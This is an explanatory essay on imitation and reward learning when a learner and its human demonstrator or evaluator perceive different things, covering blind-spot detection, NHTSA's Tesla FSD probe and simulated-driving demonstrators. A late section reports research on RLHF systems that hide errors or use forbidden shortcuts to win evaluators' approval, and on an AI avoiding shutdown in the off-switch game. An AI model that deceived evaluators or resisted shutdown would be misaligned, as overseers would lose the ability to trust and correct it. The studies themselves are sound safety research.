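| Judgements of the learner's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| The demonstrator's action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each disagreement | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections while the learner plays | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Feedback on random states gave the best results, but a person can't easily jump from one random traffic situation to another. Among the realistic options, corrections were clearly better with the lenient judge. A demonstrator who recognises bad fruit moves away from it, so the recordings contain few situations near it. The learner moves towards all fruit, so a supervisor has to correct it near the bad fruit. With the strict judge, the difference disappears because the supervisor corrects the learner as soon as it deviates from the best action, which keeps it on much the same path as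 the demonstrator.

The review was meant to make demonstrations more informative. After each one, the judge checked every state where the learner would have acted differently and decided whether the learner's action was acceptable. With the lenient judge, this made the results worse. Moving towards a bad fruit is harmless while the fruit is far away, so the judge accepted that action in those states. The learner then moved closer and reached states that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, it would have asked for help at the first disagreement and been told to move away.

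The results for FlappyBird show what this does to a learner that asks for help in flagged states.

| | Reward, strict judge | Requests for help | Reward, lenient judge | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Trained on demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Trained on reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
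| Trained on corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With corrections from the lenient judge, the learner asked only 14% of the time and closed 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking. That is a good result for so few questions, but a reward of −125 is still bad. Only flying high near copper pipes carries a penalty of more than 10 points, so the learner must still have been flying high near them. With reviewed demonstrations from the lenient judge, the learner did worse than if it had never asked.

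These tests used a warning threshold that weighted missed blind spots and unnecessary questions equally, which would be a poor choice for a car. Engineers can lower the threshold when mistakes do more harm than questions.

Collecting corrections is riskier on a real road than in the games, because the learner has to approach the hazard before anyone can correct it, and the supervisor must notice the problem and intervene in time. Demonstrations are safer to collect but also less informative, because the learner doesn't approach the hazard during them.

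### A hazard with no visible clue

The classifier in step 3 can only work if blind spots are related to features the learner perceives. For example, a car with no concept of an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle in an unusual colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state this assumption, but their experiments don't test it much. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the learner always perceives where the fruit is. In FlappyBird, the wind comes from copper pipes close to the ground, and the learner perceives how high the pipes are.

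In the blind corner example, a visible clue lets the car catch more hazards with the same number of requests for help. Suppose again that 5% of corners hide a hazard, and that a van is parked at half of the hazardous corners and 5% of the clear ones. A car that asks for help wherever there is a van asks at 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.25% of corners and catches half of the hazards. If all corners look identical to the car, asking at a random 7.25% of them catches only 7.25% of the hazards.

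The definition also causes a problem because it counts a corner as a blind spot if the learner's action is ever unacceptable there. A hazard sometimes occurs at corners without a van, so for a car that never brakes, those corners are blind spots too, and a perfect classifier would make the car ask for help at every corner. The hazard occurs at 34% of the corners with a van and 2.7% of those without, and the car needs this difference to ask selectively. Catcher avoids the problem because the left half of the screen has no bad fruit. On real roads, where almost any street might contain an ambulance, engineers would probably have to estimate how often the learner's action is unacceptable, not just whether it ever is.

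A clue can also disappear while the hazard remains. If the council bans parking near corners, the vans will be gone and the car will stop requesting input there. The rule against pale roads failed in the same way when ice formed without frost.

### When no known feature explains a correction

Judging whether an action is acceptable doesn't explain why it is or isn't. For robots that infer a reward from people's behaviour, another warning sign is that none of the rewards they can represent explains what the person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty isn't enough to detect this, because a robot may be unsure which of its hypotheses is right and still assume that one of them is.

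Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup over a table, and the only relevant feature it knows is height. Someone pushes the arm 20 cm sideways to keep it away from a hot pan, and the arm also rises by 2 cm. If the robot assumes that one of its hypotheses is right, it can use only the 2 cm rise as evidence of what the person wants. It concludes that the person wants cups carried higher, so it carries later cups higher but still over the pan.

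The paper's remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its hypotheses explain the person's input, and to let that confidence determine how it uses the input. A person who wanted more height would have pushed straight up, so the sideways push should lower the robot's confidence. The researchers showed this on a robot arm with seven joints, using demonstrations of movements and physical corrections during a task.

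Suppose a push scores one unit higher under the hypothesis "wants more height" than under "doesn't care about height", and Z is the same for both. The push then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(β), where β is the rationality parameter from the previous section. This factor is about 148 if β is 5, but only 1.1 if β is 0.1. A robot that infers a low β because it has no good explanation for a push therefore hardly changes its estimate, which at least prevents it from learning something false.

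The learner at the fork took its low β as a sign of carelessness, but a missing feature would explain it equally well. The robot can't tell from β alone which explanation is right, so it has to ask or compare situations.

The check can also miss a hidden hazard. If the person lifts the arm straight up over the pan, a preference for more height explains the push perfectly. The robot then wrongly infers that preference with high confidence, and nothing warns of the error.

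After a robot detects that a feature is missing, it still has to learn that feature. A person can teach it by guiding the arm, as in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. Recent methods for asking people better questions, such as *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions*, help only if the hazard, or something close to it, is among the candidate features. If none of the robot's sensor readings depend on heat, engineers have to add a sensor or let the robot hand control to a person near every pan.

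### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when it can't see. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), reports four crashes after a Tesla using FSD entered an area with sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. About 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

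FSD has a counterpart to the blind-spot model. When Tesla began to give up radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. The assumption about visible clues seems likely to hold here, because glare and thick fog change the image, whereas the simulator-trained car had no sign of the ambulance.

The crashes raise doubts about how well the software works. On 18 March 2026, the regulator, by then looking at nine crashes, moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost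 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The suspected defect had also changed, from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver in 2026. The opening document for the new stage, which has the same title and date as the closing one, covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more incidents for NHTSA to examine. NHTSA also extended its concern to an updated version of the detection software. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

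A late warning can be almost as bad as none. In the two games, the demonstrator answers immediately, but a driver needs time to look up and take over. If that takes two seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres before anyone brakes. The system therefore has to detect a loss of visibility well before the driver has to take over.

More sensitive detection also means more false alarms. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how often the detection software is right and wrong, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training data contain. It also asked about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking, why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and which reduced-visibility conditions the system can't recognise. Tesla can answer the last question only for conditions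 someone has already identified as a problem, and the same difficulty applies to blind spots in general.

The documents are good evidence that these cars crashed in poor visibility with FSD engaged, and that warnings came late or not at all. They don't establish that the drivers could see what the cameras missed, since glare and fog impair human sight too. NHTSA writes only that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. The documents also don't show whether radar would have prevented the crashes. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but the title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented them.

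Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes also requires mileage, and NHTSA was still asking for the monthly figures in July. It believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla has said publicly that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't yet know which cars had the updated detection software.

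The case still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them, including the details of each crash and the tests of the detection software, to 23 September. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but it can end without one.

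## Hazards that the learner senses and the demonstrator does not

Machines can carry sensors for hazards that people can't perceive. Suppose a technician shows an inspection robot its route through a chemical plant, and one corridor contains carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell. The robot's gas detector gives a high reading there, but the technician walks straight through on ten mornings in a row.

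The recording shows the technician carrying on while the gas reading is high. The technician would have done the same if the air had been clean and the detector oversensitive, so these choices don't indicate whether the reading means danger. A robot that copies them learns to walk through gas at its normal pace. Some remedies for causal confusion would make this worse because they remove inputs that the demonstrator doesn't respond to, including the gas reading.

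### How a crossing becomes a safety label

The constraint inference methods described earlier treat every state the demonstrator visited as safe. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) explicitly makes the same assumption. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a safety controller with provable guarantees, but they also assume the demonstrated trajectories are safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) do the same in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*.

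Such methods certified the short road at the fork with the unseen hazard because the learner lacked a feature. In the corridor, the assumption still misleads the learner even though it has the feature. If the constraint is a limit on the gas reading, the error can also extend beyond the corridor. Ten crossings at 300 parts per million rule out every limit below 300, so the robot will then accept that concentration in any building.

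To train off-road robots on a large scale, engineers record where a vehicle drove and label that ground as passable, which saves them from labelling images by hand. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) notes that such data have labels for only one class, the ground already driven. Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, compare several ways of extending these labels. In one, software divides the image into regions such as grass or dirt trail, and counts a whole region as passable if the vehicle's path overlaps it by at least 5%. If a person crossed a dark yard without falling into an open drain, and the software treated the yard as one region, this rule could label the drain passable too.

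The rule is less risky than it sounds, because ground that can't carry a vehicle usually stops it at once. The rule also doesn't count undriven ground as unsafe. In a field test in forest and on gravel, the best of these models drove 99% of the route without help and did better than a model trained on human labels. But driving over ground only shows that similar vehicles can cross it. Bonilla and colleagues point out that a robot heavy enough to crush a bush will label bushes as passable, and a smaller robot that learns from those labels will get stuck.

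### What ten crossings prove

How much a crossing proves depends on whether the demonstrator would have noticed the hazard. As an illustration, let h be the probability of a hazard before anyone crosses, and d the chance that the demonstrator would notice a real hazard and avoid it on any one crossing. If these chances are independent, the probability of a hazard after n crossings is

h(1 − d)ⁿ / (h(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − h)

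With h = 10%, d = 20% and ten crossings, (1 − d)ⁿ is 0.107 and the probability of gas falls to about 1.2%. With d = 0, it stays at 10% however many crossings there are. If the only downsides are the detour and the possible harm, a detour is worthwhile at 1.2% only if the harm is more than about 85 times as bad as the detour. At 10%, the harm only has to be more than ten times as bad. A learner that wrongly assumes the technician can smell the gas will therefore take risks it should avoid.

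The first four rows of the table leave out any harm that a crossing might have caused, and the last three are based on the assumption that the demonstrator can't notice the hazard.

| Assumption about a real hazard | Probability of a hazard after ten crossings |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator has a 20% chance of noticing it each time | 1.2% |
| One person in five always notices it, and the same person made all ten crossings | 8.2% |
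| The learner gives equal odds to a 20% chance each time and no chance at all | 5.8% |
| The demonstrator can't notice it | 10% |
| Each crossing has a 50% chance of causing visible harm, and none occurred | 0.01% |
| Each crossing has a 1% chance of causing visible harm, and none occurred | 9.1% |
| Any harm appears only after the recording ends | 10% |

In the second row, repetition adds nothing because the same person crosses every morning with the same sense of smell. Ten crossings by ten different people would lower the probability to 1.2%. In the third row, the probability never falls below 5.3%, however many crossings the learner records, because there is still an even chance that a hazard, if there is one, is of a kind the demonstrator can't perceive.

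Harmless outcomes are separate evidence of safety, even if the demonstrator noticed nothing. If ten people walk across a dark yard unhurt, their path probably has no open drain. But this evidence is weaker when harm is less likely to show up in the data. Someone who breathes asbestos fibres may fall ill decades later, and a headache from carbon monoxide may start after the technician has switched off the recorder.

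Engineers can also remove the evidence by discarding every demonstration that ended in an injury, as they might when they want clean examples. All the remaining crossings are then harmless whether or not the hazard is real, so the probability stays at 10% unless the learner knows how many demonstrations they discarded.

### Inferring what the demonstrator could not perceive

To choose the right row of the table, the learner needs an estimate of what the demonstrator perceives. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer this from the demonstrator's mistakes. Their earlier blind-spot model looked for gaps in the learner's own view, whereas this one has a well-informed observer look for gaps in someone else's. It describes each action in four steps:

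1. A list b marks each feature of the world that the person can't perceive.
2. The person receives the true state without those features.
3. The person fills the gaps with assumptions, for example that the air is clean.
4. The person takes the best action for the state they have assumed, except that with probability η they act at random.

The observer works backwards from the recorded actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the true states s₁, s₂ and so on:

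P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) P(η) Πᵢ Σ_s P(s | sᵢ, b) π(aᵢ | s, η)

Here s is a state the person may have assumed, and π gives the probability of their action in it.

For example, suppose the technician can either enter the corridor or go round it, and η is 10%. A technician who perceives the gas enters only through a random action, with a probability of 5%, while one who assumes the air is clean enters with a probability of 95%. Each crossing therefore multiplies the odds that the technician can't perceive the gas by 19. If η is 40%, the probabilities are 20% and 80%, and the factor drops to 4. It is harder to tell whether a careless technician can perceive the gas, because carelessness could also explain the crossing.

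Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran into this difficulty in both of their experiments. In the first, a simulated agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it couldn't tell the colours apart and assumed that everything was green. It also took 10% of its actions at random. From 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent perceived distances but not colour. Its estimate of the rate of random actions was less accurate, with 40% as the most likely value. When the researchers fixed this rate, η, at 1% in the model but made the agent act at random 30% of the time, the model attributed the random actions to blind spots that didn't exist.

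In the second experiment, human participants had two minutes to memorise three recipes, then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors. Confusing salt with sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and forgetfulness and other slips for 17. The model had to identify which of 14 ingredient locations, up to three, each person was misjudging. It found exactly the right pair about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. That is a good result for such noisy data, but a robot that relied on the model to decide whose approval to trust would usually get at least one location wrong.

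The observer in this model already knows the true state, the best policy and which actions were errors, but the inspection robot doesn't. The robot has to work out whether the gas is dangerous, and the technician's behaviour is consistent with both a harmless gas and a dangerous one that the technician can't perceive. If the robot learns from a safety manual that carbon monoxide is dangerous, it can infer that the technician didn't perceive it. Without the manual, modelling the technician's senses only stops the robot from counting the crossings as evidence that the gas is safe.

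### Mistaken beliefs about what will happen

People can also perceive everything relevant and still misjudge what their actions will do. A driver may see an icy bend and take it at 60 km/h, believing the tyres will grip. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver knows how the car will move, so it may infer that the driver doesn't mind leaving the road.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer the mistaken belief instead. They assume that the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

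Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

R is the reward, V is the value of the next state s′, and γ discounts future value. T normally describes the real physics, but here it describes what the person expects to happen. The method first finds the T that best explains the person's actions in tasks with known goals, then uses it to infer what the person wants in new tasks. For the driver on the ice, it could infer that the driver wants to stay on the road but overestimates the tyres' grip.

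In a simulated grid world, standard reward inference failed on demonstrators with mistaken beliefs but recovered accurate rewards once it used the learned T. Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. They crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The method inferred that they expected a slower game, worked out where they meant each command to take the craft, and chose the command that would actually take it there. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

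The method needs to know the person's goals. A variant that had to learn goals and beliefs together did much worse in the grid world. The method also needs more than one task, because with only one it can explain any action by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. The researchers therefore used nine landing sites. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general framework for inferring biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge. It stresses that an observer can learn nothing useful about a person's aims or beliefs from behaviour without first assuming something about the person.

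A robot that is present during the task has more evidence of what the person has seen, because it can watch where they look. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person who comes home to find most objects moved. A robot follows the person and uses their position and the direction they face to estimate which objects they have seen. It keeps one map of where the objects are and another of where the person thinks they are. The second map was off by about 0.36 metres per object on average.

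The robot can then mention the objects that the person is wrong about and needs for the next activity. With one way of prompting a language model to choose these objects, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. With another, 56% of its choices were relevant, and it found 86% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first because people dislike wrong recommendations. The second is probably better for hazards, where missed warnings matter more. Kolb and colleagues mention warning workers about unnoticed hazards as future work.

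As it stands, this method would fail with gas because it assumes that people perceive everything in front of them. The robot's rule for when to speak matters too. In *MindHelper* (2026), a simulated robot corrects a person's false belief only when the belief blocks the person's task. A technician who thinks the air is clean can still finish the round, so a robot with this rule would not warn them about the gas.

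### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

The same mismatch arises when people judge an AI system's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons of attempts at a task, much like the comparisons used to train the feeding robot. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the system has full information but the evaluator sees only part of what it did, such as a log file. They assume evaluators consider what the system might have done, given what they saw, and judge the attempt by its average value over those possibilities.

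Let J be the average true value of a policy's attempts, and J_obs their average value as the evaluator judges them. Some attempts look better than they are and others look worse. Let E⁺ be the average amount of overestimation and E⁻ the average amount of underestimation, so that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Standard RLHF finds the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which it can be worse than the policy with the highest J:

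- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher, and so is J_obs. The system gains approval by making evaluators overestimate it.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower, but so is J. The system sacrifices real value to show evaluators that it did well.

At least one of these must provably occur whenever neither policy is optimal by the other's standard and the same events always produce the same log. The RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger. For the right side to be larger too, E⁺ must have risen or E⁻ must have fallen.

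Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the error appears in the log and −6 if the assistant hides it, while not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks the assistant hid a failure with probability p values that log at −6p. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it unless the evaluator is suspicious enough to put p at 5/6 or higher.

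Suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can choose to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the assistant skipped the installation, training favours producing the log, a problem called overjustification.

A natural remedy is to design the learning algorithm to account for what the evaluator couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four test cases where standard RLHF chose a bad policy, the adjusted algorithm found the best policy in three. In the fourth, it still chose a policy that hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors, so the algorithm couldn't infer from the feedback how much the evaluator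 would object to suppression. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous there too.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) takes the idea further. In a well-known experiment, evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it had only moved in front of it. An algorithm that models the evaluators' beliefs can credit their approval to grasping. It would likewise treat the technician's crossings as approval of walking through clean air, which is correct but doesn't help the learner deal with gas.

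People don't hold beliefs about every detail of a situation, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs using a limited number of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". The feedback is enough to work out what the evaluator values if their beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate the possible combinations of features. If an evaluator always assumes the air is clean, their beliefs about gas never vary in this way. The work is theoretical, and nobody has a complete list of the features that a real evaluator uses.

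Experiments with language models suggest that the problem is real. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators misjudged 31.3% of a model's programs before RLHF and 45.7% afterwards, as wrong answers became more convincing. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks where a rater sees the result but not a forbidden shortcut. In some tasks, use of the shortcut rose to nearly 100%.

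Li and colleagues argue that models of the evaluator's beliefs, which someone has to specify by hand, don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead give a second model the full record and keep training it to find violations. This largely stopped the use of forbidden shortcuts, while new tricks often got past monitors that didn't learn.

Training on human approval favours whatever behaviour the evaluator misjudges, whereas the carbon monoxide in the corridor doesn't move to wherever the technician is least able to notice it. The evaluator's chance of noticing a problem can therefore fall as training goes on, and an engineer who measures it before training may overestimate it afterwards.

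### When the learner is wrong about its own sensors

A robot may discount people's approval because they lack its sensors, but its own sensor may be faulty. Suppose 1% of corridors contain dangerous gas, and the detector raises an alarm in 99% of those and in 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 corridors, it raises 99 true alarms and 495 false ones, so five alarms in six are false. The model of Ramakrishnan and colleagues would not catch these errors, because it assumes that the observer's view, here the robot's, is correct. If the detector is stuck at a high reading, everyone who walks past seems unable to perceive gas.

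In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the trade-off in general terms. They show that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the robot is wrong about which features people care about or how rational they are. They suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

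*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person who can switch off an AI with the same goal, when each may have information the other lacks. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the AI to avoid being switched off. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the AI defer less. These results describe optimal play, in which the AI has accurate information about how reliable its observations are. A robot with a stuck detector lacks that information and could resist shutdown for the same reason as a robot whose readings are correct.

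A robot is safer if it treats people's approval and their warnings differently. It can ignore the technician's crossings as evidence about gas and still obey when the technician waves it back from a corridor with normal readings, since the technician may have heard a pipe hissing. When only the detector indicates danger, the robot can stop, report the reading and wait for someone to check it with another instrument. But stopping can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there and causes a crash.

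The formula for crossings also shows when the robot should distrust its own sensors. Suppose its camera detects what looks like a large oil spill in a well-lit corridor, with a 10% chance that the spill is real, and people notice and avoid such spills 95% of the time. If one person walks straight across the spot, the probability falls to about 0.6%. People notice carbon monoxide 0% of the time, so the same crossing wouldn't change the probability that the gas is present. The robot can't learn either percentage from the demonstrations, so engineers have to measure what people notice in trials with known hazards, and test the robot's sensors on the same hazards.

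## Restricting the demonstrator to what the learner can perceive

In simulated driving, unlike in the gas-filled corridor, the demonstrator usually has better sensors than the learner, because engineers build it that way. The two-stage method they use takes its name from *Learning by Cheating* (2019). They first train an agent that reads the exact layout of the streets and the position of every road user from the simulator. This agent then teaches a second one, which has only camera images. The first agent can learn to drive without having to interpret images, and the second then has a competent driver to teach it as it learns to interpret them.

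Human driving data are expensive to collect in a simulator, so programs of this kind now supply most of the demonstrations there. For some years, engineers improved the demonstrators by giving them more information, and better demonstrators produced better learners. In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues point out that learners have since levelled off well below their demonstrators, and they propose to fix this by removing some of the demonstrators' extra information.

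### Three mismatches in simulated driving

Nguyen and colleagues started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based demonstrator for the driving simulator CARLA. It predicts collisions from the exact positions and movements of everything within 96 metres. They distinguish three mismatches between such a program and its learner:

- Visibility asymmetry: the demonstrator reacts to things outside the learner's view. PDM-Lite brakes for a passing vehicle before it comes into view, so the recording shows braking without a visible cause.
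- Uncertainty asymmetry: this is the difference in precision from the first section, which lets the demonstrator pass other cars with very little margin.
- Intent asymmetry: the demonstrator knows the whole route, while the learner receives a single target point somewhere ahead. The learner may not find out in time that it has to change lanes.

To reduce the first two, they changed the demonstrator. The new version, also called LEAD, differs from PDM-Lite in several ways:

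- It ignores road users that the learner's sensors can't pick up, such as a pedestrian behind the car. Software counts how many pixels of each one the learner's camera receives, and the rules also allow for weather and time of day.
- It stops only for traffic lights in the camera's view.
- It drives no faster than the traffic around it, even where the speed limit is higher, because the learner sees speed signs only now and then.
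- It brakes near visible hazards even if its calculations don't predict a collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are, which leaves a wider gap.

The last three are habits of caution.

### What the learner gained

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same model on equal amounts of driving from each demonstrator, along the same routes. They tested it on two benchmarks, Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) and Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m). The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The table gives infractions per kilometre on Longest6 v2, and its last column also includes later changes to the learner's navigation input.

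| | Original demonstrator | Restricted demonstrator | Restricted demonstrator, new navigation input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, Longest6 v2 | 22.51 | 34.05 | 42.13 |
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 83.56 | 84.94 | 89.29 |
| Share of route completed, Longest6 v2 | 70.7% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
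| Driving outside the lane | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Running a red light | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Leaving the route | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Getting stuck | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

With the restricted demonstrator, collisions with vehicles fell by about half and red-light violations by more than 90%. The pedestrian figures are less certain because the three models trained on each dataset drove roughly 150 km in total, so rates of 0.05 and 0.02 per kilometre correspond to about eight and three collisions. The learner also completed less of each route, although this difference is within the variation between training runs.

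In an earlier manuscript, Nguyen and colleagues attributed the whole 11.5-point gain to visibility, but in the published paper they attribute it to the visibility and uncertainty changes together. They made all of these changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Knowing this would be useful for safety, because hiding road users takes information away from the demonstrator, while slower driving and wider gaps add caution.

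The navigation changes gave the learner three target points instead of one and removed a small network that had tied the planned path too closely to the target. They added about 8 points on Longest6 v2 and 4 on the short routes of Bench2Drive, where restricting the demonstrator had added roughly a third as much. But departures from the route tripled, because the learner no longer steered sharply back to the target point after drifting off course.

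The restricted demonstrator's own scores hardly changed. It scored 73 on Longest6 v2, the same as PDM-Lite, and 96.8 on Bench2Drive, where PDM-Lite scored 97.0. It finished 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite. On the Longest6 v2 routes, it completed 93% of the distance on average, while PDM-Lite completed all of it, so it must have committed fewer infractions to reach the same score.

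A demonstrator with less information may even teach the learner more. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues show the restricted program pulling into an unsafe gap, as a learner might, and then maneuvering out of it. PDM-Lite would have waited, so its recordings would not have shown how to recover.

A large gap remains in unfamiliar places. The final system used more data, more sensors and a larger network, and reached 62 on Longest6 v2. But in a town missing from its training data, it scored 4.04 on a distance-adjusted version of the driving score, compared with 58.50 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues also improved results on real driving data, but for this they used only the simulator's labels of what was in each scene, so those results don't show that the demonstrator's caution carries over to real roads.

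### Hiding a hazard doesn't make the demonstrator careful

Suppose engineers disconnect the demonstrator at the blind corner from the roadside camera but leave the rest of its program unchanged. The demonstrator then never detects a hazard, so it never brakes. The learner can copy it perfectly, so the imitation gap is zero, but the car hits every hazard. The average cost is 5.00 per corner, slightly worse than the 4.80 from copying the informed demonstrator.

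The demonstrator is worth copying only if it also allows for hazards it might not see. If it brakes at every corner, the cost falls to 1.00. In LEAD, engineers wrote rules that make the demonstrator more cautious in darkness, in rain and on turns. None of the changes listed above makes the car slow down beside a parked truck that might hide a child. Someone would have to think of that case and add a rule for it.

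### Training the demonstrator on the learner's results

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) introduces A2D, a method in which the demonstrator keeps its full information but learns to act in a way that is good for the learner to copy. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state. A2D follows DAgger but adds a step to each round. Before the learner trains on the demonstrator's actions, A2D adjusts the demonstrator's policy to raise the reward the learner would earn by copying it. One of the paper's test cases is a parked truck with a child behind it.

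This direction is the average of

[π_D(a | s) / π_L(a | o)] × Q_L(o, a) × ∇ log π_D(a | s)

The last factor is the change that makes action a more likely in state s. Q_L(o, a) is the reward the learner can expect after action a, given only its own observation o. The fraction corrects for the learner having chosen the actions.

At the blind corner, Q_L is the average score given earlier: −1 for braking and −5 for carrying on. The demonstrator still knows whether the corner is clear, but this update teaches it to brake either way. Warrington and colleagues prove that the learner ends up with the best policy its observations allow if the updates are exact and the policies are flexible enough.

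In practice, the method estimates Q_L from the outcomes of actual runs, which depend on the hidden state. This biases the update. The bias is reported to be small in most environments, but it could be serious at the blind corner, where every run past a clear corner would train the demonstrator not to brake.

Two small grid worlds show what the method can do. Each step subtracts 2 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 20, and hitting the hazard subtracts 100. In Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice that only the demonstrator can locate. In Tiger Door, the learner can press a button to reveal what it can't see at first.

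| Average reward | Frozen Lake | Tiger Door |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed demonstrator | 10.66 | 6 |
| Learner copying it | −26.6 | −54 |
| Best possible for the learner | 4 | 2 |

The best the learner can do is walk around the lake in one world and press the button first in the other, Tiger Door. A2D reliably found both policies, while training on reward alone didn't find a good one from images in the same number of steps. In Tiger Door, A2D had to train the demonstrator to press a button it didn't need, a check that fully informed demonstrators normally leave out.

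In the truck test, run in CARLA, a child was present in half of the trials. The informed demonstrator slowed down only when there was a child. A learner that copied it kept its speed until the child came into view, which was often too late. With A2D, the learner avoided collisions but needed more practice than with plain copying. On real streets, a child behind a truck is far rarer, so the training would contain fewer collisions to learn from.

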